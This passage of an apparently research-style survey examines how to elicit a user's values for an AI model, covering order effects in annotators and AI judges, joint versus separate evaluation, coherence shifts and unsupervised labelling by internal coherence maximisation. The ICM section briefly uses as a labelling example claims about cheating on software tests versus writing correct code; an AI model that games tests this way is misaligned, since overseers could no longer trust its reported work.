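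The study can't show how much of the instability came from order. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They did not have one group answer in a fixed order and another in the reverse order. A changed answer might come from the layout, the previous case, the person's mood, indifference or a real change of mind.

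### Order effects among people who label data

If annotators' answers depend on what they have just seen, a reward model trained on those answers will learn that dependence too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit preference data for shifts in a rater's state, on the premise that a reward model can absorb such bias and training can then amplify it. Evidence on the size of these shifts is uneven, and much of it comes from tasks other than comparing chatbot replies.

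The clearest figures on repeated labels come from *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), in which two annotators marked whether stock phrases in research papers were annoying. Without telling them, the researchers showed each annotator 80 items again. One changed 19 labels (24%) and the other changed 13 (16%). These rates are close to what the kidney study implies for two answers to a divisive case. One annotator also marked more phrases as annoying in a second batch, labelled on different days. In one set of recent papers, that annotator's rate rose from 5.6% to 10.0%. Two annotators are too few to estimate how much annotators in general vary.

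An annotator working on *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next text seemed more objective than it otherwise would have. The paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech. Dana might likewise find a moderately blunt reply gentle after reading five harsh ones.

In a much larger experiment, order had little effect. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, had people correct an image model that drew a box around a face in a blurred picture. In a single session with 359 people, the model was right 60% of the time overall, but some people saw most of its mistakes early, some late, and some spread evenly. Average accuracy was 75–76% in all three groups. The clearest effect was on difficult pictures with a misplaced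 box, where the final boxes of people who had seen many early mistakes overlapped the model's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. In another experiment, with 354 people and two sessions, the model's performance in the first session didn't affect how far people agreed with it in the second.

This result is reassuring for tasks with a right answer. What an annotator saw earlier doesn't change where a face is, and people can check the picture. Dana has nothing similar to check when she decides whether a reply is too blunt, so the result is weaker evidence about values than the trolley surveys are.

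The order of replies can also matter within a single comparison. If annotators tended to prefer whichever reply came second, a reward model might learn about position instead of quality. In the 27,734 filtered entries behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where replies appeared in random positions, people chose the second reply almost exactly half the time. They had no overall preference for either position, although opposite preferences in different people could have cancelled out. Order may matter more when questions are spoken. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analysed 548 experiments in Gallup's telephone surveys and found that people mostly favoured the option they heard last, especially when the question was hard to follow. *Same Words, Different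 Judgments* (2026), in which people rated pairs of replies as text or audio, also reports effects of reply order and of how far through the task people were.

Seeing an AI system's opinion before forming their own may anchor people to it. In *First Impressions* (2026), shoppers read customers' reviews of a product and an AI summary. Their attitudes followed the summary more closely when it came first, by 0.25 on the study's scale, with a standard error of 0.05. The influence of the customers' reviews didn't depend on their position. The participants were shoppers rather than annotators, but an assistant that opens by telling Dana "you seem to prefer gentle feedback" could affect her next answer in the same way.

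Language models that act as judges have a separate problem, usually called position bias. On average, the twelve AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the two replies swapped places, and they favoured the reply shown first. The three models in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* favoured the second, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 choosing it over 60% of the time, on data where people had favoured neither position. Developers can swap the replies and ask an AI judge again without it remembering its earlier verdict. They can't do this with Dana, and a model's position bias doesn't show whether she has one.

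### What four remedies can fix

The easiest remedy is to randomise the order of the questions for each person. This prevents a single order from biasing everyone's answers in the same way and, as *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) notes, makes similar items less likely to follow each other. It also spreads any drift in an annotator's labelling evenly across different kinds of item. The annotator whose rate of "annoying" labels went up therefore distorted the overall rate more than the comparisons between kinds of phrase.

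Randomising the order of questions averages the effect without removing it. Across both orders, people in the 2015 survey gave Switch an average of 3.7, halfway between the 3.2 of those who saw it first and the 4.2 of those who saw it second. There is no reason to treat 3.7 as the right answer. When a person answers only once, chance decides which order she sees and therefore which answer the system records. Randomising can also make two annotators who think alike appear to disagree, because each saw different items just before.

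Randomizing the order of items doesn't help with differences between sessions either. If correcting a bad model one week made people suspicious of its replacement the next, shuffling each week's items wouldn't remove that suspicion. Pesenti and colleagues say a developer would then need different people for each session, but that doesn't work when the goal is to learn one person's values.

Repeating a question shows how stable an answer is. Taking the majority answer works well when a person is sometimes careless, but it helps little when they are torn. Suppose Dana has a real leaning and gives the matching answer 86% of the time. If her answers on different days are independent, the majority of three will match her leaning about 95% of the time. If she gives the matching answer only 60% of the time, the majority will match about 65% of the time, which is barely better than asking once.

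Repeating the questions also fails to reveal an order effect if every repeat comes in the same order. Someone who always sees Push before Switch may give the same biased answer each time and look stable. To isolate the order effect, an interviewer needs some repeats in the original order and some in reverse. If Dana changed her answer 20% of the time in the same order and 35% of the time in reverse, about 15 percentage points would be due to order. One person would have to answer many questions before an interviewer could distinguish that difference from chance, so this check suits a large group better than one user.

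A system can record uncertainty by storing how firmly someone holds an answer along with the answer. If Dana picks the blunt reply six times out of ten, the system can record 60% instead of treating her last choice as final. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 60% corresponds to a score gap of 0.4, while one recorded choice with nothing to balance it pushes the gap up without limit. With the 60% recorded, the assistant can be careful or ask again before acting on the difference. But 60% could mean that Dana is indifferent, torn between two things she cares about deeply, or inclined to want different things in different moods. Asking her how sure she is won't reliably expose an order effect either, since having a stable opinion made little difference to how much order affected the philosophers.

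The last remedy is to let people revise. In the larger kidney study, a window let participants confirm each choice or go back. They went back less than 2% of the time for every repeated case, even though they changed 12–14% of their answers to the divisive cases across repetitions. Boerstler and colleagues used this option to catch slips, and it seems to have caught few. Someone who has just chosen is still in the same mood, has the same cases in mind and sees no conflict. To prompt a useful revision, the system would have to show Dana her earlier answer to a similar question, preferably on another day, and ask whether both answers still seem right.

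### How much this counts against single questions

If an interviewer records answers to Push and Switch and doesn't allow revisions, the order of the questions will determine whether at least a fifth of people appear to treat the two cases alike or differently. The 21-point gap between the two orders gives the minimum share, and the true share may be higher because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. For closely related moral cases, this is a serious objection to making early answers final.

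Order effects are a much weaker objection to asking about one thing at a time. In the kidney study, people gave the same answer to easy cases at least 99% of the time on average, even though the order kept changing. Most questions an assistant needs to ask about Dana's calendar are probably easy in the same way. An interviewer that asks about one thing at a time can also keep related questions apart. If *Order effects in moral judgment* is right that the preceding case has to come immediately before to affect an answer, even a few unrelated questions in between would help. But Dana would then be less likely to notice when two of her answers conflict.

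Holistic elicitation lets Dana notice this, but the order of the cases can still affect her answers, because she has to read one case first. If the order has shifted her judgements, she can preserve and justify the shift by adjusting her principles to fit those judgements. The philosophers who saw Switch first and then endorsed the Doctrine of Double Effect may have done this. Software that weighs all her answers together would be affected by the shift too.

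Schwitzgebel suspects that a wish to be consistent contributes to the order effect. People who begin with Push tend to adjust their rating of Switch to match, while people who begin with Switch more often rate the two differently and can defend the difference with a principle. Both outcomes are coherent, and they resemble the two positions Dana can reach by keeping her rule or limiting it.

Holistic elicitation can give people a chance to reconsider their answers. The 2015 survey included puzzles that described the same risky choice in terms of how many people would be saved or how many would die. Among philosophers facing their first such puzzle, 32% took the risk with the "saved" wording and 79% with the "die" wording. When a puzzle followed one with the opposite wording, the share taking the risk was closer to 50% among both philosophers and other academics, so the wording made less difference,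 though it still had some effect. The same wish for consistency may explain part of that change. An interviewer who has to act on the answers could go further and work through Dana's cases in one order and later in the other. Where the results differ, the interviewer could show her both and ask which she would want her assistant to follow.

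## Whether considering values together clarifies or changes them

When an interviewer shows Dana two of her answers that conflict and asks which one her assistant should follow, she may notice something she missed when answering each question alone. She may also persuade herself of whatever makes the answers consistent. Psychologists have evidence of both, mostly from experiments on ordinary choices such as which dictionary to buy or which job to take.

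### Two dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and wanted to spend between $10 and $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both, while others saw only one and thought it was the only one in the shop. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on rationality, gives the average prices they were willing to pay:

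| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | $24 | $20 |
| Judged side by side | $19 | $27 |

People judge options alone in separate evaluation and side by side in joint evaluation. Hsee attributes the switch to how easily people can judge each feature without a comparison. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. People who see only one dictionary therefore judge it mostly by its cover. Once they see both, they learn that B has twice as many entries and give the number of entries more weight.

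The $4 gap between the dictionaries when students judged each one alone could be chance, but the reversal as a whole is too large for that. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews many similar results. In one, students set salaries for two programmers. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 but had written only 10 programs in the language the job required, while the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. When each was judged alone, the one with better grades got $32,700 and the more experienced one got $26,800. When they were judged side by side, the one with better grades got $31,200 and the more experienced one got $33,200.

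A reversal doesn't show which judgement is better, but Hsee (1998) comes close to showing it. People who saw only one set of dishes valued a set of 24 intact dishes more than a set with 31 intact dishes and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. It contained the same 24 dishes, so anyone who got it could throw the rest away and be no worse off.

Dana could make the same kind of mistake with comments on her story. Suppose one reply lists twelve problems in a flat tone, and another warmly lists six of them. If she reads only one reply, she can tell whether it is warm but not whether it has missed anything. If she reads both, she can see that the warm reply left out half the problems, which helps her if she mainly wants to improve the story.

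### Context without a comparison

An interviewer who asks about one ambiguity at a time can sometimes get the same benefit by adding information to a single question. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. Player J held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, while player S held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. All the students knew that lower distortion was better, but only half learned that most players on the market had ratings from 0.002% to 0.012%.

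| What people knew | How they judged | Player J | Player S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower distortion is better | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| Lower distortion is better | Side by side | $228 | $204 |
| The range on the market as well | Alone | $222 | $177 |
| The range on the market as well | Side by side | $222 | $186 |

When people were told the range, the combined responses of those who saw only one player ranked the two in the same order as the responses of those who saw both. Seeing both players had mattered because it helped people understand the numbers, and a sentence giving the range did this just as well.

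Knowing the possible range strongly affects single judgements. In another experiment, 294 students rated a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10 using a score on an unfamiliar test. When they had no information about the test, the average rating was 5.1 for an applicant with 1,100 points and 5.8 for one with 1,400. When they knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3.

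An interviewer could likewise show Dana a very gentle reply and a very blunt one before asking about anything in between. But bluntness has no real range like that of distortion ratings on the market. If the bluntest example were fairly mild, an ordinary blunt reply would look extreme, so the interviewer's choice of examples would affect her answer.

Standard RLHF already uses joint evaluation, since annotators compare two replies to the same prompt. Holistic elicitation goes further by asking people to compare their judgements about different situations.

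### Punishments that don't fit together

*Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001; final version 2002) argues that when people judge cases in isolation, their judgments form a pattern they would reject if they could see all of it. The paper attributes this to people comparing a case mainly with others of the same kind. Most of us would call an eagle large and a cabin small, because we compare the eagle with birds and the cabin with buildings. This is harmless in conversation, but a jury that judges a fraud only against other frauds may punish it more heavily than a serious injury.

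They tested this on 1,035 people in Travis County, Texas, who were eligible for jury service. Each person judged one of three pairs of legal cases in which a company had injured someone or cost someone money. In one pair, a company's childproof cap failed and a child was hospitalized, while another company sold repainted cars as new. Each company made about $150 million a year and had already paid $500,000 in compensation. Some participants set punitive damages in dollars, and others rated how severe the punishment should be. Everyone judged one case alone, then opened the other, said whether it deserved more, less or the same punishment, and judged it on the same scale.

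Averaged over the three injury cases, the median award was $1 million when people judged the injury alone and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial case. Awards in the financial cases did not change significantly. The severity ratings showed the same pattern, so people's difficulty in turning outrage into dollars doesn't fully explain the change. People also gave more to public causes that protected human health, such as detecting skin cancer in farm workers, when they compared them with environmental causes, such as protecting coral reefs, than when they judged them alone.

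This supports joint consideration, because most people think injuring a child is worse than overcharging for a car, and participants gave that belief too little weight when they judged the cases in isolation. But the comparison always came second, so some of the change may be an order effect. Participants also couldn't revise their first judgement. They never saw the whole pattern of isolated awards, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have rejected it.

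Sunstein and colleagues don't recommend showing juries a few comparison cases. Any small selection would be arbitrary, and a lawyer could choose cases that push the award up or down. They would rather give judges more power to correct awards. They also doubt that people have an internally consistent set of moral intuitions underneath their judgements, which is a problem for reflective equilibrium as well as for juries. One critic, Mark Kelman, questioned how much coherence matters at all, as they report in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*

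An interviewer who chooses which of Dana's answers to put side by side has the same power as the lawyer.

### Living with one option at a time

People often compare options side by side but then live with only the one they chose. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that this can lead them to choose badly, because a difference that stands out in a comparison may hardly matter afterwards.

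In one experiment, people judged ways of settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When people saw the two side by side, 75% found the first more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. Comparing the settlements makes the extra $100 easy to see, but people can easily feel the unfairness without a comparison. Someone who takes the first settlement gets more money but may resent the neighbour for years.

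Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, says that the experiments leave open whether either side-by-side or separate judgement is reliable. When people change their minds after seeing both options, that doesn't tell us which answer to use. The choice seems to depend on how the feature being judged affects the person. The number of problems a reply finds affects Dana's story whether or not she notices it. The tone matters mostly through how she feels while reading, and she will read one reply at a time. So a designer has reason to trust her side-by-side judgement about thoroughness and her separate judgement about tone.

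The same distinction applies to a result about voters. When voters compared two candidates side by side, they chose one who would create 5,000 jobs but had been convicted of a minor crime over one who had a clean record but would create only 1,000. When they judged one candidate at a time, they rated the one with the clean record higher. The 4,000 extra jobs would matter to the people who got them even if no voter could tell whether 1,000 was a lot.

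### How a good location changed the value of an office

These experiments mostly compare different people, so they can't show how one person's values change during a decision. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak measured this in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004). They looked for coherence shifts, in which a person's ratings change to fit the decision the person is moving towards. They predicted these shifts from network models like Thagard's, in which the features and the decision influence each other.

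In the first experiment, 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, imagined that they were about to graduate and were looking for a job in marketing. Before seeing any offers, they rated eight features, such as a private office or a long commute, from −5 (highly undesirable) to +5 (highly desirable). They also rated how important salary, holidays, commute and office were, from 0 to 8. After an unrelated task of 5 to 10 minutes, they saw two offers from department store chains:

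| | Bonnie's Best | Splendor |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $40,800 | $39,400 |
| Holidays | Generous | Minimal |
| Commute | 40 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Workspace | Cubicle | Private office |

The offers were fairly evenly matched until the researchers added a location. For half the students, Splendor was in a lively part of town with good shops and restaurants, and Bonnie's Best was in a dull industrial area. For the other half, the locations were swapped. When Splendor had the good location, 92% chose it, and when Bonnie's Best had the good location, 72% chose Bonnie's Best.

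It makes sense to choose a job partly for its location, but the students also changed their ratings of the other features. Those who chose Splendor liked its features more, and the features of Bonnie's Best less, than they had at most half an hour earlier. Those who chose Bonnie's Best shifted the other way. The importance ratings also moved apart for everything except salary. By tipping the decision, a lively neighbourhood seems to have made a private office matter more to students, though it gave them no reason to think so.

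The ratings also became more consistent with each other. A measure of how closely the ratings and the choice were related (1 is the maximum and 0 means no relation) rose from −0.22 to 0.48. Students were confident too, averaging about 4.2 out of 5, although the offers were closely matched except for location.

### Shifts before the decision

People might have been justifying a choice they had already made. The second experiment tested this with another 80 students and no information about location. The students were told to put off deciding because another company might buy one of the chains and cancel its new jobs. While they waited, they rated the features, and then said which job they were leaning towards. Finally they heard that the sale was off, made their choice and rated the features again.

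Simon and colleagues combined desirability and importance into one score, which is positive when the ratings favour Splendor and negative when they favour Bonnie's Best:

| Final choice | Before the offers | While waiting | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie's Best | −0.11 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| Splendor | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Among the students who chose Bonnie's Best, three quarters of the shift came before they committed. Those who chose Splendor shifted much less, and their change before the decision could easily be chance, so the evidence for early shifts comes from only one of the two groups. Some students in the Bonnie's Best group may also have privately decided while they waited, since only 4 of the 80 students chose against their earlier leaning.

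The table also shows that the two groups differed before they saw any offers. Most students chose the job their first ratings slightly favoured, and the shift widened that job's lead. Simon and colleagues found no sign that coherence shifts reverse preferences. For Dana, this would mean a session is more likely to turn a slight leaning towards candour into a strong one than to make her prefer kindness. But her assistant has to weigh candour against other things, so an exaggerated leaning could still lead it to give her the wrong replies.

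### Faded within a week

In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) repeated the job choice with 28 students and found that the shift in their ratings had disappeared a week later. On average, the students' desirability ratings favoured the job they chose by 0.41 before they saw the offers, 0.95 just after choosing and 0.10 a week later.

The change in importance ratings faded less completely. Before the offers, students' ratings averaged 5.7 out of 8 both for the aspects on which the job they later chose was better and for those on which it was worse. Just after the choice, the averages were 5.9 and 4.6, and a week later they were 5.2 and 4.8. About 0.4 points of the 1.3-point gap remained, although with 28 students that could be noise.

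A second experiment, with 82 students, used a much shorter delay. Each student chose between the same two jobs and then between two new ones. They answered the final questions after a 10-minute distraction, less than 15 minutes after finishing the first choice. Simon and colleagues grouped the students by their choices in the two pairs and found that the ratings had returned to about their original level in three of the four groups.

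The fading was less general than "three of the four" suggests, because the exception, the students who chose Bonnie's Best, made up 63% of those facing the first choice. Their average lead for that job was 0.31 before the offers and still 1.19 at the end. Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suggest that accepting a long commute and a cubicle for the sake of money may have made these students think harder about their choice.

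The wording of the questions is another complication. The first and last questionnaires asked about a cubicle in general, while the one at the time of the choice asked about the cubicle "at Bonnie's Best". Some students may have rated that cubicle more favorably because it came with a higher salary, so the ratings could rise and fall with the wording without any change in what the students valued. Simon and colleagues reply that this can't easily explain why so many features moved in the predicted direction. The Bonnie's Best group also supports their view, because its ratings were still high when the last questionnaire returned to the general wording.

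They expect some shifts to last longer, for example when the features are new to the person or the person keeps returning to the decision. Someone who regrets buying a car may rethink the purchase every time they buy petrol. Dana may also keep returning to her decision about her assistant, because every new reply gives her a reason to reconsider it. The students also had nothing real at stake.

### Distortion or a clearer view?

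A shift in ratings might mean that people have worked out what they wanted, as Lee and Holyoak (2021) argue in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*. They had people rate snacks from 1 to 100 for overall appeal, pleasure and nutrition, choose between pairs, and then rate each snack again. The questions had the same wording each time, and people saw the snacks one at a time in a new random order. The chosen snack's ratings still rose by an average of 2.8 points relative to the rejected one's, so changes in wording can't explain all such shifts.

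Part of the gain may be a statistical artefact. Suppose someone usually rates an apple at 60 and crisps at 55, but the first time happens to rate them at 52 and 58. They choose the apple, and later rate the two at 60 and 55. The apple's score relative to the crisps has risen by 11 points, although their preferences haven't changed. Lee and Holyoak cite several studies in which ratings spread further when people made their choice between the two rounds of rating than when they made it after both, so the artefact isn't the whole explanation. It should also matter less in the first job experiment, where the location the researchers assigned drove most of the choices.

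Lee and Holyoak then replaced the choice with other tasks and had people choose only at the end. They measured how far the ratings had already moved towards the snack that each person would eventually pick:

| Task between the first two ratings | Shift towards the later choice |
|---|---|
| Say how similarly you would like the two snacks | 3.2 |
| Say how similar the two snacks are | 2.2 |
| See two snacks and say when you would eat one of them | 1.7 |
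| See one snack and say when you would eat it | 1.2 |

The last figure could be due to chance. The others show that people's ratings spread apart even when they neither choose nor expect to choose, and that the spread is larger when the task involves comparing values. The researchers conclude that thinking about options makes people's sense of their value more precise. In support, they found that later ratings predicted people's choices, confidence and speed better than the first ratings did.

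This is weaker support than it seems. If a passing thought distorted someone's rating of a snack and the distortion lasted until the choice, the later rating would also predict the choice better than the earlier one. To tell distortion from clarification, we would need to know whether the new ratings still predict what the person chooses after the experiment's effects have worn off.

If comparing two snacks can change people's ratings, so can comparing two replies, which means piecewise elicitation can't avoid coherence shifts just by asking one question at a time. Telling Dana to make all her commitments fit together may cause larger shifts, but these experiments didn't test that.

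### One counterexample, six hours later

A change in moral belief can last longer than most of the shifts in the job experiments. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) is about the principle that when lives are at stake, people should use "whatever means necessary" to save as many as possible. Most people agree with this principle, but nearly everyone also thinks it is wrong to kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others.

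In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories in the morning. Only one group read the story about the transplant, which came last. Everyone then rated the principle, among other statements, on a slider with no numbers, which made it hard to remember an exact answer. About six hours later, 67 of them came back, judged some unrelated stories and rated the principle again.

Those who had read about the transplant agreed less with the principle. The gap between the groups was 0.79 standard deviations in the morning and 0.59 later that day. The decline within the transplant group could easily be due to chance.

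The second experiment added people who first rated the principle in the afternoon, so they had no morning answer to remember or stay consistent with. Horne and colleagues measured the effect as the chance that a random person who hadn't read about the transplant would agree with the principle more than a random person who had. That chance would be 50% if reading about the transplant had no effect.

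| When people rated the principle | Chance of higher agreement without the transplant story |
|---|---|
| In the morning | 81.5% |
| Again in the afternoon | 79.6% |
| Only in the afternoon | 67.3% |

The last figure matters most because it suggests that people revised the principle without anyone asking them to. It is also the smallest, so some of the lasting change in the other group may have come from the morning rating itself, although the afternoon difference between the two transplant groups could be due to chance.

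Nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so a change of mind has to be inferred from the difference between groups. Only about a third of the participants returned in each experiment. Their morning ratings were similar to those of the participants who didn't return, which makes it less likely that dropout produced the result.

It is also unclear what people revised. Horne and colleagues admit that some may first have read "whatever means necessary" without thinking of killing an innocent person. The transplant story would then have shown them what the sentence implied, and their values might not have changed. Likewise, if the interviewer mentions Dana's dying grandmother and Dana drops her rule about never softening the truth, she may have found that the rule never matched what she meant. That would be clarification, and there would be no reason to expect it to fade.

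### Why one change faded and the other lasted

The best explanation is probably that the counterexample taught people something and the job offers didn't. After reading about the transplant, people know of a case in which the principle leads to an answer they reject, and they still know it six hours later. Choosing Splendor teaches people nothing new about private offices. They only have to settle a close decision, and once they have, they no longer need the exaggerated ratings.

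This fits what Simon and colleagues say about new and familiar features. Students already knew what a long commute was like, but many people may never have tested a principle about saving lives against a hard case. It also fits their network model, in which a decision temporarily changes how active each element is, while learning changes the links between elements.

But the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. One measured the same people before and after, while the other compared groups. One was about desirable features of jobs, and the other was about a moral principle that people may have felt they should apply consistently. The delays also differed. Horne and colleagues tested for their effect after six hours, which is longer than 15 minutes, but they didn't test whether it lasted a week. The students who chose Bonnie's Best also kept their shift for at least 10 minutes, even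 though no obvious counterexample had prompted it.

A fairer test would split one group of people between the two kinds of task and question everyone after the same delays. Half could choose between two assistants that differ in candour, and half could read a case in which their own rule about candour gives a terrible answer. If learning explains the difference, ratings should drift back in the first group and stay changed in the second.

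### What Dana's final answer is worth

Suppose Dana spends an evening comparing her commitments. By the end, she is confident that she wants candour whenever the stakes are high, and she no longer thinks tone matters much. She is confident about that too. The session could have partly produced these views. In the job experiments, people also finished with more consistent ratings and a confident choice, and adding a location had produced some of that consistency.

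A coherence shift would increase both her confidence and the fit between her answers, so neither can show whether one has happened. An algorithm that scores her commitments for coherence has the same problem. If it uses her ratings from the end of the evening, it may find an excellent fit between commitments she wouldn't recognise as her own the following week.

The interviewer's incidental choices could also have large effects. Suppose Dana tries two sample assistants, and the blunt one happens to reply faster. She picks it for its speed, then rates bluntness as more important and warmth as less important than she did before. If the system stores those ratings, it will make her next assistant blunt even when a warm one would be just as fast. Recording why she chose would help, but only if she knows that speed was the reason.

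### What to ask a week later

A delayed retest can separate some of these possibilities. The developer would ask Dana for her ratings before the session, at the end of it and at least a week later, using the same wording each time and not reminding her of her earlier ratings. If her ratings return to where they began, the assistant shouldn't rely on what she said at the end of the session. If they stay changed, she might have learned something, or the session might have had a lasting influence on her.

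With a large group of users, a developer can tell these apart by adding an irrelevant push, as Simon and colleagues did with the location. Suppose people rate the importance of candour from 0 to 10, and the average before the session is 5. Everyone then has the same discussion and tries the same two assistants, but for a random half the blunt one is faster, and for the rest the gentle one is. At the end of the session the two groups average 7 and 4. The results a week later could look like this:

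| Averages a week later | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | The session had no lasting effect |
| 6 and 6 | The effect of speed faded, but both groups kept something from the discussion |
| 7 and 4 | The speed of an assistant had a lasting effect on what people say they value |

A third group that rates candour at the same times but has no session would show how much ratings change without one. A fourth could have the session but skip the ratings at the end, as some participants in the transplant experiment did, to check whether giving an answer makes people more likely to keep it.

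Such a study needs more people than most of the studies described here. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, it needs about 63 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between them. If only a third return, as in the transplant experiments, the developer has to recruit about 190 for each group.

Even a shift that lasts in both groups may not be an improvement, because everyone could have heard the same persuasive but bad argument in the discussion. Researchers can also check whether the ratings predict how people react to the assistant in ordinary use. If Dana said that tone no longer mattered but keeps asking for gentler replies, her earlier answer better reflected what she wants.

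A return to the original ratings is also hard to interpret. The last questionnaire in the job experiments asked about features one at a time, without showing any offers. Someone who had learned from a comparison that 20,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary might forget it within a week and go back to judging by the cover, but the answer they gave while comparing would still be the better one. So the developer should ask Dana twice at the retest, first about each commitment separately and then with the conflicting ones side by side. If she gives her original answer when she sees a commitment alone but repeats her answer from the session whenever she sees the conflict, then her answer from the session is a judgement she reliably makes but doesn't keep in mind.

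## Whether language models can search for coherence on people's behalf

Few users would spend an evening comparing their commitments and then take a retest a week later. A language model can read fifty or even five thousand commitments without tiring. It could search for the most coherent set of judgements and give it to Dana, or it could just find the conflicts and leave her to resolve them. Researchers have studied the first option much more than the second.

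### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which labels a set of examples without using any human answers. It relies on a pretrained model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. Each example is a claim, such as "reply A is more helpful and harmless than reply B", and ICM has to mark it true or false. It looks for the labels that give the highest value of

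U = α × P − I

P measures mutual predictability. For each example, the model estimates the probability of that example's label given all the other examples and their labels. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. I counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The weight α usually starts at 50.

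Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, another says the reverse, and the other two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code. Favouring honesty and correct code creates no contradiction, and each verdict makes the other easy to guess, but favouring lying and cheating creates no contradiction either. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, P is −0.42 in the first and −2.04 in the second, and U is −21 and −102. The honest labels score higher because the model already associates honesty with harmlessness. In Thagard and Verbeurgt's pure problems, reversing every belief left the coherence score unchanged. ICM breaks that tie using whatever the model learned from its training text.

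Contradictions have little effect on U. Raising the probability of one label from 50% to 53% adds 2.9, while a contradictory pair subtracts only 2. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly. The consistency check is still necessary, because without it the search can give every example the same label, which makes all the labels easy to predict. This almost always happened when the examples were comparisons between replies.

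### How the search works

A thousand true-or-false claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so ICM can't try them all. It uses a version of simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse state in order to escape a local optimum. It labels a few examples at random, typically eight, and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an example, which may already have a label.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
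3. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent pair of labels for those two examples and keep the pair with the highest U.
4. Keep the changes if U has risen. If it has fallen, keep them with probability exp(change in U / T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

When T is 10, a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept, and when T has fallen to 2, the chance is 8%. Like the greedy algorithm for coherence, the search takes one example at a time, but it can reverse earlier decisions. When the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately because later steps corrected most of the errors.

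### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 models on ICM's labels and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on other labels:

| Task | With ICM's labels | With other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (reference answers) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (reference answers) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one annotator per pair) |

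The last row covers preferences, where ICM beat human labels. But the test counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority vote of four people. A single annotator's labels reflect that person's mistakes and peculiarities, so training on them makes it harder to predict a majority. If Dana labels the data for her own assistant, the assistant has to learn her peculiarities too.

The method also worked on a commercial model. Wen and colleagues used it to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on the labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Another of Anthropic's reward models did the scoring, so the scores measure agreement with the company's standard for a good reply.

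It is less clear how much of this success came from coherence. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tried simpler methods on the same tasks. On the comparisons between replies, the model's accuracy after seeing one example with a random label was within one percentage point of its accuracy after seeing several correctly labelled examples. Seeing the format of the task apparently helped the model more than seeing the right answers. The team also had trouble reproducing ICM. In their run on these comparisons, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the search had covered all 256 examples.

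The amount of computation is also a problem. ICM has to recheck every existing label whenever it considers a new one, so the work grows with the square of the number of labels. For 256 labels it takes at least 33,000 passes through the model, which took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four high-end chips. Ten times as many labels would take a hundred times as many passes. ICM still needs far less computation than exhaustive search, and Dana's fifty commitments would take little, but thousands of her past judgements would need one of the simpler methods.

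### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. The poem that mentioned the sun was always the right answer, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The preference was perfectly consistent, but the pretrained model doesn't associate mentions of the sun with better poems, so nothing steered the search toward that pattern over any other. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can only bring out concepts that are already salient to the model.

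This is the paper's most important result for Dana. She prefers blunt comments on applications and gentle ones on stories, which is common enough that a model might guess it. But if she also has an unusual preference, such as hating to be praised before noon, no amount of searching for coherence among unlabelled replies will reveal it.

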